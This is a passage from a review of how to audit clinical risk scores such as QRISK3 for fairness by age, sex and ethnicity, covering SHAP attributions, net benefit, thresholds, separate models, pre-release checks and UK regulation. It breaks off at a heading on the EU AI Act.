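Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, fitted one model and split its attributions by age. The model, a random survival forest with 58 predictors, used records from 245,614 people over 50 in south-east Scotland to predict a first fall or related injury. From the people used to fit it, the researchers selected 6,928 whose predicted risk was close to the average for those who did not fall, and compared the 2,362 under 65 with the 4,566 who were older. Atrial fibrillation generally lowered the predicted risk in the younger group and raised it in the older one.

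Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, is unlikely to protect anyone from falling. Patient selection may have contributed to this result, because a younger person whose atrial fibrillation raised the score a lot would have been less likely to be in the low-risk range. Atrial fibrillation is also uncommon under 65, so the result may depend on few patients.

The researchers compared the distributions of attributions between groups with a rank-sum test. Splitting patients by ten variables, including age and dementia, they found 221 pairs of factors that seemed to interact. That is at least 42% of the pairs tested, since ten variables can form at most 525 pairs with the 58 predictors. Some of these interactions may only reflect how common a factor is in each group, as in the stroke example. But adding all 221 pairs to a standard Cox regression raised its C-statistic from 0.805 to 0.811,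 so at least some of them were informative.

In *Symptom-Based Predictive Model of COVID-19 Disease in Children*, Antoñanzas, Perramon and colleagues (2021) fitted a separate model for each age band, using data from primary-care centres and hospitals in Catalonia. The models predicted whether a child with symptoms would test positive for COVID-19, not whether the child would develop a future illness. They argued that in a single model, patterns learned from one age group could influence the contribution attributed to each factor in another.

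Some symptoms had opposite effects on the prediction in different models. Fatigue raised the predicted chance of infection in the model for all ages but lowered it in the model for children aged 0 to 5. A fever lasting one or two days lowered it in the all-ages model but raised it in the model for young children. Loss of taste or smell was the leading factor at ages 6 to 15. The model for younger children left it out because they could not reliably report it, so their ranking cannot show whether it matters at that age.

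Separate models also have less data. The model for younger children used data from 448 patients and had an AUROC of only 0.63 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.67). Antoñanzas and colleagues warn that attributions from a model this weak represent reality less well. The model chosen for all ages was also a different type from the two age-specific models, which could explain some of the differences.

*A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* (Meyer, Mejia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that estimates a person's "biological age" from six blood measurements and sex, built on data from a private hospital in Bangkok. The researchers compared each patient with healthy people within about two years of the same age. They argued that a single reference group for everyone could hide meaningful departures from what is normal at a given age. In patients with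 chronic kidney disease, creatinine, a standard marker of kidney function, contributed most to a raised biological age.

The result is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the model works equally well at every age. Matching on age also removes the differences between age groups that an auditor may want to explain, so matching suits comparisons within an age band.

The most direct way to audit a score already in use is to split its attributions by age and sex, because this describes the model that clinicians use. Separate models for each group describe relationships in the data. If a factor matters much more in the model for younger women than in the existing score, the score may be miscalibrated for younger women with that factor. QRISK3 already has separate equations for men and women, so an auditor can compare many of its weights directly and needs SHAP mainly to summarise their combined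 effect.

### A leading factor that changed with the age range

Gao, Chiariglione and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning aggregates polygenic risk scores and electronic health records*, predicted Alzheimer's disease in white UK Biobank volunteers. They ranked the factors by importance, once for everyone aged 40 and over and once for those aged 65 and over. Age ranked first in the wider group but third in the older group, behind two polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants. In the older group, the leading genetic score was more than three times as important as age.

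Their other results show that age itself had hardly lost its effect:

| | Aged 40 and over | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 457,936 | 88,309 |
| People who developed Alzheimer's | 2,177 | 1,318 |
| Odds ratio per year of age | 1.23 | 1.195 |
| Standard deviation of age | 8.0 years | 1.5 years |
| AUROC from age and sex alone | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The coefficient for age, which is the logarithm of its odds ratio, is 0.21 per year in the wider group and 0.18 in the older one. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of age in each group gives a typical contribution of about 1.7 in the wider group and 0.3 in the older one. The contribution would still have fallen to 0.3 if the coefficient had stayed at 0.21. Age dropped in the ranking because UK Biobank recruited few people over 70, so everyone in the older group was nearly the same age.

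The two analyses also overlap, since the 1,318 older cases are among the 2,177. An auditor should use age bands that don't overlap. They should also publish each factor's effect per unit beside its rank, because with ranks alone, a narrow age band can make any model seem to rely less on age.

Gao and colleagues' lists also show how correlated entries affect a ranking. Diabetes appears twice in the top 20 for the wider group, as a hospital diagnosis code and as the volunteer's own report of a doctor's diagnosis, but only the hospital code appears in the list for the older group. Comparing the lists entry by entry would suggest a difference between the groups that might disappear if the two entries were combined.

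### What attributions have exposed in records

Attribution has been more useful for finding problems in the data. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* (2024), Grout, Gupta and colleagues used American records to build models for diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic lung disease and heart attacks. They calculated SHAP values for 5,000 patients per disease and showed the leading factors to a clinician.

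One of the top factors for heart attacks was an assessment of the patient's risk of falling. The researchers suggest the model may have used it as a sign of old age and frailty. Two equally frail people could therefore get different scores if only one of their clinics had recorded the assessment.

In the model for high blood pressure, some of the leading factors were drugs that treat it. The researchers had meant to exclude anyone who was taking these drugs but had no diagnosis code. Some of these patients remained in the data because of alternative spellings, coding errors and missing links between drugs and their categories, so the model was partly predicting a disease that doctors were already treating. After the researchers removed these patients and retrained the model, its AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.922.

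The change is small overall, but it could be larger in a group with more missing codes. That group would contain more of these easy cases, so the model would appear to work better for the patients with the least complete records.

Grout and colleagues also tested whether a patient's history reveals characteristics that a developer might leave out. They predicted gender with 98% accuracy and current age to within four years on average. Race was harder to predict, but they still did better than chance. The records therefore contain this information, but the results don't show that a disease model uses it.

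The evidence is more direct for models like TRisk. Rao and colleagues report that, in earlier analyses, transformers trained on health records captured sex without receiving it as an input. An auditor could measure how much this affects the scores by deleting sex-specific entries from a sample of records and recalculating the scores. A large change would mean that the score depends on entries that some men and women don't have.

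The same earlier work found an association between glaucoma drugs and heart failure that changed over the years. The change coincided with a switch in glaucoma treatment from beta-blockers to a different type of drug, so the same category in the record had come to represent different medicines. Comparisons between age bands should therefore use the same calendar years, or a change in prescribing could look like an effect of age.

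### What attributions can say about fairness

Attributions can differ between groups even when a model is fair. Many cardiovascular risk factors multiply risk more at 40 than at 80, and several of QRISK3's weights change with age to allow for this. A model that gave smoking the same weight at every age would look more consistent but could be less accurate for both younger and older patients.

Some differences between groups follow from the way SHAP works. SHAP measures attributions relative to the model's average prediction, so if a model raises the score for Black patients, race will normally have a positive attribution for them and a negative one for white patients. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) mostly found this pattern in treatment for opioid addiction, and interprets it as race having different influences in the two groups. The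 result shows only that the model uses race and in which direction, not whether its predictions are too high or too low for either group.

Similar attributions don't prove that a model is fair either. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, tested this with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They produced maps of the areas that most influenced each prediction, averaged the maps within each ethnic group and compared the averages:

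consistency = 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and the consistency score runs from 0 to 1. With one mapping method, the five groups scored between 0.89 and 0.92, so the model seemed to use the same parts of the eye in every group. But its sensitivity ranged from 54% in white patients to 77% in patients of Indian origin, which means it missed a much larger share of disease in some groups than in others.

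The researchers compared only images that the model had classified correctly, which makes the study less useful for audits. They left out the missed cases that cause the gap in sensitivity, and in those cases the model may have relied on the wrong part of the image. The researchers acknowledge that failures specific to a group remain unexplored.

Groups can also differ greatly even when the consistency score is 0.89. Suppose three factors account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total attribution in one group and 30%, 30% and 40% in another. The first factor's share halves and the smallest factor becomes the largest, but the score (using base-2 logarithms) is still 0.89. An auditor who uses this measure on health records should publish the shares.

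Like C-statistics, attributions can miss an error in a group's baseline risk. If women have their own equation and reference group, lowering every woman's score by the same amount doesn't change their attributions, because SHAP explains only how each score differs from the reference group's average.

Researchers increasingly treat fair explanations and fair predictions as separate questions. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found that the quality of explanations for language models differed by gender even when the models showed no significant bias. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, also cites evidence that fair predictions and fair explanations need not go together. Neither used health records, but the same problem could affect a clinical audit. If SHAP describes a model less accurately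 for women than for men, an apparent difference in which factors drive the score for each sex may be an error in the explanation. An auditor can check this by replacing each patient's leading factors with reference values and testing whether, in both sexes, the score changes as much as the attributions imply.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a review of more than 300 publications, proposes a general standard that people whose relevant information is the same should receive the same explanations, whatever protected group they belong to. This is reasonable for a loan, where an applicant's race should be irrelevant, but harder to apply to age in a cardiovascular score, because age is both a protected characteristic and the strongest risk factor. Someone still has to decide which differences by age are medically justified, because the standard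 doesn't specify them.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that methods applied after a model is built, including SHAP, can never certify that its reasoning is fair. One reason is that a developer can manipulate the results. KernelSHAP tests a model on artificial combinations of inputs, so a developer could program the model to detect these and give unbiased scores only for them. They also argue that the fairness of a model's reasoning depends on cause and effect, which patient records can't establish without further assumptions. This second reason is more relevant to a public health service, where deliberate deception seems unlikely.

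Attributions are therefore most useful for deciding what to check next. Yan and colleagues suggest using their method to compare groups defined by sex, ethnicity or deprivation, but they note that it doesn't calculate fairness metrics. To follow up their result for atrial fibrillation, an auditor could take people under 65 with the condition and compare their predicted risk of a fall with the share who actually fell. If the model predicted 5% but 8% fell, the low attribution would have pointed to a real underprediction. If 5% fell, the score would be right on average for these patients, even if the attribution looked odd.

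## Benefit, harm and the effect of remedies in each group

An auditor cannot judge the harm to patients from a gap in error rates or attributions alone. A missed heart attack and an unnecessary prescription do different amounts of harm, and a remedy that closes the gap can leave patients worse off overall.

### What happens to patients after an error

A younger person who scores below the threshold is not offered a statin and may conclude that nothing needs to change. Scott, Li and Rothwell (2026) examined this risk in *Potential of earlier primary care health checks for prevention of cardiovascular events* because England may lower the starting age of its NHS Health Check from 40 to 30. They used the Oxford Vascular Study, which tries to find every heart attack, stroke and similar event among about 94,600 people registered with nine practices. Between 2002 and 2023, 217 people aged 30 to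 44 had a first event, and 155 of them would have been eligible for the earlier check.

The researchers calculated what each person's QRISK3 score would have been before the event. The median was 2.5%, and 148 of the 155 people (95%) scored below the 10% threshold, including all 49 women. Yet 88% of the 155 had at least one treatable risk factor above its target, such as smoking, high blood pressure or raised cholesterol.

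This analysis included only people who had an event. Without the scores of people who stayed well, it cannot show that QRISK3 underestimates risk at this age. First events occurred at a rate of 50 per 100,000 people a year, or about 0.5% over ten years, so a score of 2.5% was about five times the average risk. If 1,000 people correctly score 2.5%, about 25 of them will have an event within ten years. The 88% figure also needs a comparison with people who stay well, many of whom smoke or have raised cholesterol too.

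The harm from false reassurance is inferred, because none of these people had the proposed check. Scott and colleagues cite possible evidence from Inter99, a Danish trial of health checks, in which mortality among women rose in areas with high uptake. They also note that many events at this age, particularly in women, have causes other than narrowed arteries, so a statin would not have prevented all of them.

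The usual concern about prescribing a drug to older people is that they will benefit little from it. Earlier statin trials included too few older adults to settle this, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2026). STAREE, an Australian trial published in August 2026, randomly assigned 9,971 people aged 70 and over to atorvastatin or a placebo. None had known cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia. The Society reports that over a median of 5.9 years, 6.0% of the statin group had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 8.3% of the placebo group, or about one event prevented for every 43 people treated. Death, dementia or lasting physical disability affected 12.8% of the statin group and 13.6% of the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance.

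GPnotebook reports that 2.7% of each group had a serious adverse event, though muscle problems, liver problems and diabetes were more common on the statin. Saying that a typical healthy 70-year-old has "little to gain" from a statin is therefore too strong. It may still be true of someone whose risk QRISK3 overestimates, or who will probably die of something else first.

Staff waste time reviewing patients whom an emergency-admission score wrongly flags. At a false discovery rate of 80%, four in five reviews are of patients who would not have been admitted. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* measured the effects of introducing one such score, PRISM, in 32 Welsh practices. In this stepped wedge trial, practices started using PRISM at different, randomly chosen times so that researchers could compare those using it with those still waiting. Among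 230,099 participants, PRISM increased emergency admissions by 1%, emergency department attendances by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. It cost the NHS an extra £76 per participant.

This measured effect is the opposite of the intended one, but some of the extra care may have met real needs. NHS Wales was also paying practices to focus on high-risk patients at the time, which makes the effect harder to interpret. The averages do not show which groups used the extra care.

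Even a correct prediction may not lead to any benefit. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 36 studies of case management for vulnerable patients, which found no significant differences in total cost, mortality or use of care.

Few studies follow patients after a clinician uses a score. The validations of QRISK3, CRISK, QR4 and TRisk and the SPARRA audit compare predictions with later outcomes. None compares patients whose GP used the score with patients whose GP did not. An auditor therefore usually has to infer the harm to a group from the score's error rates in that group and from treatment trials.

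### Net benefit in the two-group example

Net benefit weights false positives by the odds at the threshold because, at the right threshold, t, the expected benefit of treatment equals its expected harm:

t × benefit = (1 − t) × harm

Here "benefit" is what treatment gains on average for a person who would otherwise have the event, and "harm" is what it costs a person who would not. At a threshold of 10%, the benefit must be nine times the harm. The formula is then:

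net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of people

In the earlier example, the younger group has 900 people at 2% risk and 100 at 20%, and the older group has 200 at 8% and 800 at 20%. The model's net benefit for the younger group is (20 − 80/9) / 1,000, or 0.011.

| Policy | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | −0.069 | 0.084 |
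| Use the model with a 10% threshold | 0.011 | 0.089 |

Without a model, the best policy for the younger group is to treat nobody. Using the model gains 0.011 per person by identifying the 100 people worth treating. The average risk in the older group is 17.6%, so the best policy without a model is to treat everybody. Using the model in this group gains only 0.004 per person, by excluding the 200 people at 8% risk from treatment. This gain is equivalent to sparing 40 in 1,000 people an unnecessary treatment without missing any events.

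The model adds more than twice as much net benefit for younger people as for older people, even though it misses 47% of younger people's events and only 9% of older people's. An auditor who looked only at the false negative rate would conclude that the model serves younger people worse. The older group's higher total net benefit is also misleading, because treating everybody would achieve most of it without a model.

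Net benefit leaves out several things that matter to patients. It counts an event at 35 the same as one at 80, although Scott and colleagues point out that a disabling stroke at 35 can mean 30 years of lost employment. It also doesn't measure how much disease remains after treatment. If statins prevent a quarter of events in the people who take them, they prevent 5 of the 38 events in the younger group and 40 of the 176 in the older one.

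### Subgroup net benefit

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it does more harm in a group with more disease. To compare groups, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues put the missing disease burden back into the formula:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

π is the share of the group who have the outcome, and λ is the proportion by which treatment reduces it. If nobody in a group has the outcome and nobody is treated, the result is 1. If everybody has it and nobody is treated, the result is 0. The treatment effect and threshold can differ between groups. The figure for the whole population is the average of the groups' figures, weighted by their size.

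The researchers tested this on models that predicted type 2 diabetes within five years in 477,558 UK Biobank volunteers. They assumed that people at 15% risk or more would be offered a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases. The results below are per 10,000 people, so a result of 9,380 is equivalent to 9,380 people staying free of diabetes and 620 developing it untreated.

| Ethnic group | No programme | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
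|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group benefited, and the gap between white and Asian people narrowed by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66), from 421 to 373. Most of the gap remained because the programme would reach only some of the people who go on to develop diabetes and would not work for all of them.

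The researchers also considered offering the programme to a random 5% of people. This narrowed the gap by 25 but made both groups worse off, because most of those selected would never have developed diabetes. The formula gives 25 only if λ is 1, and about 14 if λ is 0.58, so the published figure may leave out the treatment effect. An auditor who judged policies only by the gap would prefer this random programme to no programme.

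Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues argue against making error rates equal for its own sake, mainly because the easiest way to equalise a metric is often to worsen it for the group that was doing better, which is known as "levelling down". In a summary of their paper, the final version of which appeared in *Epidemiology* in December 2025, they say that fairness methods often have this effect in practice. They recommend trying to raise the subgroup net benefit of the worst-off group instead.

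This aim conflicts with maximising total benefit only when resources are limited, because otherwise each group can have whatever model and threshold suit it best. In the paper's second case study, of a lung cancer screening model, only 3% of people could have a scan. Choosing thresholds to favour the most deprived fifth, instead of to maximise total benefit, raised that fifth's result by up to 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the population's by up to 0.8. If both figures describe the same choice of thresholds, everyone else lost about 2 per 10,000 on average.

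Paulus and Kent (2020) argue in *Predictably unequal* that fairness concerns apply specifically to decisions where one prediction leads to something people generally want more than the alternative, such as a place in a scarce programme. A limited number of SPARRA reviews fits this description better than a statin offer, which the NHS can make to everyone above the threshold.

### Who chooses the threshold, and other objections

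Both versions of net benefit depend on the chosen threshold. In England, NICE chose 10% for statins, but a patient who dislikes taking tablets might reasonably want a higher one. In the older group, the model's gain over treating everybody is 0.004 at a 10% threshold and 0.016 at 15%. At 5% it is zero, because everyone in the group is above the threshold. The usual approach is to plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend exploring a range of treatment effects too.

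The policy a model is compared with can also determine whether the model narrows or widens the gap between groups. If statins prevent a quarter of events, the subgroup net benefit with no treatment is 9,620 per 10,000 in the younger group and 8,240 in the older one. The model raises these to 9,648 and 8,462, narrowing the gap from 1,380 to 1,186. But if the practice was already treating every older person and no younger ones, the gap was 1,169, so the model widens it by 17 even though both groups benefit.

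A rule that favours the worst-off group would nearly always favour older people, because they nearly always have more disease. Much of this difference is biological, whereas a higher rate of disease in an ethnic group or among more deprived people may reflect an injustice that a health service should try to correct. Applied to age, the rule could take treatment from younger people, who have more years to lose.

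Errors in the records also carry over into the measure. In the earlier example of under-diagnosis, groups A and B had the same true risk, but their recorded risks were 11.0% and 7.7%. Group B would therefore appear healthier before any treatment, with a subgroup net benefit of 9,230 compared with 8,900 for group A. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for unequal measurement error.

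*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* found that subgroup net benefit was the only one of the 63 metrics it reviewed that measured clinical usefulness. The review describes this metric as particularly relevant but in need of more testing on real data. It also suggests requiring a minimum acceptable performance in every group instead of equality at all costs. This would avoid rewarding models that achieve equality by performing worse for the better-served groups, though someone would still have to set the minimum.

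### Fairness constraints in training

A developer can build equality into a model by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = prediction error + μ × gap in false negative rates

A larger μ trades predictive accuracy for a smaller gap. According to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026), such constraints can narrow gaps in false negative rates but may lower overall accuracy or improve results unevenly for minorities. The review says developers should document these trade-offs and justify them clinically.

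In the two-group example, equalising the false negative rates substantially reduces one group's net benefit without improving the other's. Treating more low-risk younger people to equalise the rates lowers the younger group's net benefit from 0.011 to −0.054, which is worse than treating nobody. Withholding treatment from older people at 20% risk instead lowers the older group's net benefit from 0.089 to 0.051, well below the net benefit of treating everybody.

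A constraint might do better if the original model fitted one group badly. But *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the comparison mentioned earlier, found that these methods typically brought no gain. If the model is miscalibrated in one group, recalibration is a more direct remedy because it corrects the risk estimates on which treatment decisions depend.

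### Different thresholds by age and sex

Changing the threshold for one group changes how false alarms are weighed against missed cases, without changing the model. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* (Xu, Usher-Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared two treatment rules in 1.05 million English patients aged 40 to 85, using the older QRISK2 score. Under the first rule, anyone with a risk of 10% or more is treated. The second rule adds anyone in the top tenth of risk for their age and sex, which lowers the threshold to 3.0% for women of 40 and 5.0% for men of 40.

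The second rule added 20,241 women aged 53 or under and 9,832 men aged 47 or under, and changed nothing at older ages. At age 40, it raised the average gain from statins by 0.14 years free of cardiovascular disease in women and 0.16 in men, or just under two months. Among people aged 40 to 49, the number needed to treat to prevent one event rose from 21 to 39 in women and from 15 to 19 in men.

These numbers may be too low. The researchers assumed that statins prevent a quarter of events, so a figure of 39 implies an average ten-year risk of about 10%. That seems high for a group whose cut-offs ranged from 3.0% to 6.6%.

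Xu and colleagues also report a higher net benefit for the second rule, 0.24 against 0.10 for women aged 50. They calculated these figures by subtracting the weighted false positive rate from the true positive rate, which ignores how many more people stay well than have an event. Ordinary net benefit can't exceed the share of people who have an event, and nine in ten of these women had a predicted risk below 7.2%, so both figures are too high to be ordinary net benefits. By the researchers' formula, treating everybody in the younger group of the example would score 0.89 and using the model would score 0.52, although treating everybody does more harm than good. The reported net benefits are therefore not evidence for lower thresholds.

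With the ordinary formula and a fixed weight of nine to one, treating people with a true risk below 10% always reduces net benefit. A 3% threshold for women of 40 makes sense only if helping one who would have an event is worth treating 32 others unnecessarily. This may be defensible because preventing an event at 40 can save more years of health than preventing one at 75, but a gap in error rates would not justify it.

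Lower thresholds for younger people can also reduce the benefit to others. Xu and colleagues compared their second rule with a single threshold of 9.2%, which would select the same number of people. The second rule gave 40-year-olds a larger gain, but women aged 54 to 73 and men aged 47 to 67 a smaller one.

In *Sex inequalities in cardiovascular risk prediction*, Elliott, Bodinier and colleagues (2024) suggest considering sex-specific risk thresholds, because a shared threshold may leave a larger share of disease untreated in women than in men. In UK Biobank, QRISK3 with a 10% threshold identified 53.7% of the men who had an event but only 16.8% of the women. Lowering the threshold to 5% for women raised the proportion identified to 58.5%.

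The case for separate thresholds by sex is weaker than the case for separate thresholds by age. About 5% of the women had an event during follow-up, compared with 10% of the men, so even a well-calibrated score would identify a smaller share of women's events than of men's. With separate thresholds, a woman at 7% risk would be offered a statin, but a man of the same age and risk would not. Xu and colleagues note that trials suggest statins reduce risk by a similar proportion in both sexes, so those two patients would benefit about equally over the next ten years.

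A lower threshold may also miss many of the people it is meant to help. In the Oxford study, even a 2.5% threshold would have missed half of the younger patients. The 11 who were male, smoked and lived in a more deprived area had the highest median score, 6.8%, but people with these characteristics are the least likely to attend a health check.

### Ethnicity and deprivation as predictors

Adding a predictor can improve decisions for one group without making them worse for another. In the diabetes study, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues fitted one model with ethnicity and one without. The model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian and Black people. Its subgroup net benefit for Asian people, the group with the most diabetes, was 32 per 10,000 lower (95% interval 16 to 49), a loss of more than half of the 55-point gain.

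Some researchers oppose using ethnicity as a predictor because it can make a social category look like a biological cause and build existing biases into the model. This is a good reason to look for more direct predictors, but dropping ethnicity before finding them makes the score less accurate for the people the objection is meant to protect. The gain in accuracy from including ethnicity also depends on good records, because it does not reach patients who are counted as white when their ethnicity is missing.

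In the lung cancer study, models with and without deprivation gave similar benefits in every fifth of the population, perhaps because smoking and other predictors already carried the same information. Developers should therefore test a sensitive predictor such as deprivation in each model and compare the groups' net benefits, because a predictor that helps in one disease may not help in another.

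### Separate models by sex or age

A separate model for each group allows every predictor to have a different weight, but each model learns from fewer patients. Markus, in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, tested this in Dutch primary-care records by comparing shared models with separate ones for men and women. One task was to predict dementia within five years in 30,985 people aged 55 to 84, and the other was to predict readmission within 30 days in 44,938 hospital patients. These are the AUROCs for penalised logistic regression:

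| Task and group | Shared model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia, men | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Dementia, women | 0.838 | 0.837 |
| Readmission, men | 0.616 | 0.611 |
| Readmission, women | 0.626 | 0.629 |

Separate models for men and women brought no consistent improvement, and the gaps in error rates between the sexes widened, especially for dementia. Only 2.3% of the dementia cohort developed the disease, so the separate model for men had about 270 cases to learn from, compared with about 530 for the shared model. The test data contained only about 90 cases of each sex, so differences this small could be due to chance. Markus did not calculate net benefit, and a wider gap in error rates does not prove that either sex would be worse off.

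Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues reduced the shortage of data by letting each ethnic group's model also learn from similar people in other groups. Even so, the separate models performed only about as well as the simpler approach of using a single model with ethnicity as a predictor.

The case for separate models is stronger when the groups are large and the disease behaves differently in each. In *Identifying individuals at high risk for dementia in primary care*, Reeves, Morgan and colleagues built separate five-year dementia models for people aged 60 to 79 and 80 to 89 in England. An earlier score had a C-statistic of 0.84 in the younger group but only 0.56 at 80 and over, barely better than chance. The new models, called DemRisk, were trained on data with 10,841 dementia cases in the younger group and 15,994 in the older.

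The model for ages 60 to 79 had a C-statistic of 0.78 and a calibration slope of 0.98. Of the people in its top 1% of scores, 37% received a dementia diagnosis within five years. The model for ages 80 to 89 ranked people less well, but 79% of its top 1% developed dementia, mostly because dementia is so common at that age. At the study's incidence rates, about 3% of people in the younger group and 18% in the older group would develop it within five years. The top 1% therefore had about 12 times the average risk in the younger group and four times the average in the older group.

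No more than 11% of the people identified by the earlier score went on to develop dementia, even at the highest predicted risks. Splitting the age range is only one possible reason for the improvement, because Reeves and colleagues also tested more predictors, used a cohort more like the patients practices would assess, and added diagnoses from hospital records. The extra diagnoses alone would increase the share of high-scoring patients with recorded dementia.

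No dementia risk model is in general clinical use, and there is no agreed treatment for people with a high score. Nobody can yet calculate DemRisk's net benefit in either age group, because the formula requires a treatment threshold and a treatment effect.

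## Checks before release and monitoring in use

Most of the audits described so far tested published models, and some tested models already in use. A health service could find many of the same faults earlier by giving each check to someone who can stop a release.

### From validation to daily use

The sequence below is good practice rather than law. At each stage, the results should be broken down by the groups chosen in advance.

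| Stage | What to check in each group | Who checks | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Ranking, calibration and errors at the threshold, in patients not used to fit the model | The developer, then an independent team | Clear miscalibration near the threshold |
| Building into practice software | Scores for invented patients whose correct scores are known | The software supplier | Any score that differs from the developer's |
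| Silent running, with scores hidden from clinicians | Missing inputs, and the share of patients at or above the threshold | The supplier and the health service | A group that gets no usable scores, or a flagged share that validation cannot explain |
| Daily use | Scores, offers of treatment and outcomes | The supplier and the health service | A fault that would have stopped the release (withdraw or correct the score) |

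A single practice has too few outcomes to do the validation itself, but it can ask for the results before it buys. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that the leaders who choose and deploy these tools have the most direct influence over whether the tools widen disparities. The article provides a pre-procurement equity checklist and sample contract clauses, with a reduced version for small organisations.

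Blocking a release can also harm patients, because the current model stays in use. If a new model underestimates risk in one group by 10% and the current model underestimates it by 30%, blocking the new one leaves that group worse off. Auditors should therefore compare a new model with whatever clinicians would use instead.

### Reporting a result and meeting a standard

The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. Several concern population groups. Researchers should:

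- describe known health inequities between groups
- say whether they prepared and checked the data in a similar way across groups
- say whether the assessment of the outcome was consistent across groups
- report differences between demographic groups in the study population
- describe any approaches they used to address fairness, and why
- give performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups"
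- discuss fairness when interpreting the results.

Researchers decide which subgroups are "key" in their own study, and they can complete the checklist without having done any work on fairness. In a copy filled in for one preprint, the entry for health inequities is "Not applicable" and the entry for fairness is "Not reported". Readers can still learn from this copy that the preprint describes no work on fairness.

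PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in *The BMJ* in 2025, is a tool for judging a study rather than writing one up. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Readers use the answers to rate how far to trust the reported performance and whether the study applies to the intended patients. In this tool, "risk of bias" means the risk that a flaw in the study distorted its results, not unfairness to a group. A study can have a low risk of bias overall and still provide almost no evidence about Bangladeshi patients, so an auditor should answer the questions again for each relevant group.

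Neither tool sets a pass mark. A paper can comply fully with TRIPOD+AI while reporting that a model misses 60% of heart attacks in one group. A standard has to specify a metric, the groups and an acceptable range.

For example, a health service might require an observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) between 0.9 and 1.1 in every ten-year age band of each sex. A group passes if its whole 95% confidence interval lies inside that range and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the group is unresolved. Even a group with a ratio of exactly 1 needs about 423 events to pass, so many small groups would be unresolved. It is more reasonable to stop the release only if a group fails, and to warn clinicians about unresolved groups while the service collects more data on them. Stopping it for unresolved groups too would keep nearly every model out of use, including models that would help the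 small groups.

### What the law requires in late 2026

#### UK medical-device rules

In the UK, software that calculates a patient's risk to guide treatment is generally a medical device, so the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to it. The UK government's 2025 letter to an advisory council, *RHC report on the regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, describes AI devices as a subset of software devices. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and performs as intended, and must monitor it once it is on the market. The regulations contain no explicit general requirement to test performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

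They also allow manufacturers to register the lowest-risk (Class I) devices on their own declaration. Many AI products reach the market this way, so their risks and benefits are poorly understood, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a news report on the commission's findings.

An earlier independent review of equity in medical devices set out a stricter principle. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises it, devices should work to the same high standard for all relevant groups, and any unavoidable differences need to be understood and mitigated, for example through calibration. The principle does not specify how large a difference is acceptable. The UK government responded to the review's 18 recommendations in 2024.

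The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched the National Commission in 2025, and the commission reported in September 2026. Its chairs write in the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that AI should reduce inequality and that every recommendation should be read with this in mind. HTN reports that the commission wants regulators to treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. The commission also recommends more regular performance reports, closer scrutiny of some self-declared products and fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

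The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October and set out priorities and next steps, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Accepting the recommendations does not change the regulations, and for now the device rules encourage subgroup testing without explicitly requiring it. The MHRA has also opened applications for the next phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out regulatory approaches on real products. This phase will focus on surveillance after release, according to Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

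#### The public-sector equality duty

Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. A health service that uses a risk score has this duty whatever the manufacturer has done. The duty covers age, sex, race and some other characteristics, but not deprivation. In Scotland, a separate duty requires certain public bodies to consider socio-economic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions.

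A court can find a public body in breach of the Equality Act for failing to investigate bias, even though the Act does not mention subgroup testing. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the force still had this duty even though the supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. An NHS body that relied only on a supplier's assurances would be in a similar position.

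#### The EU AI Act

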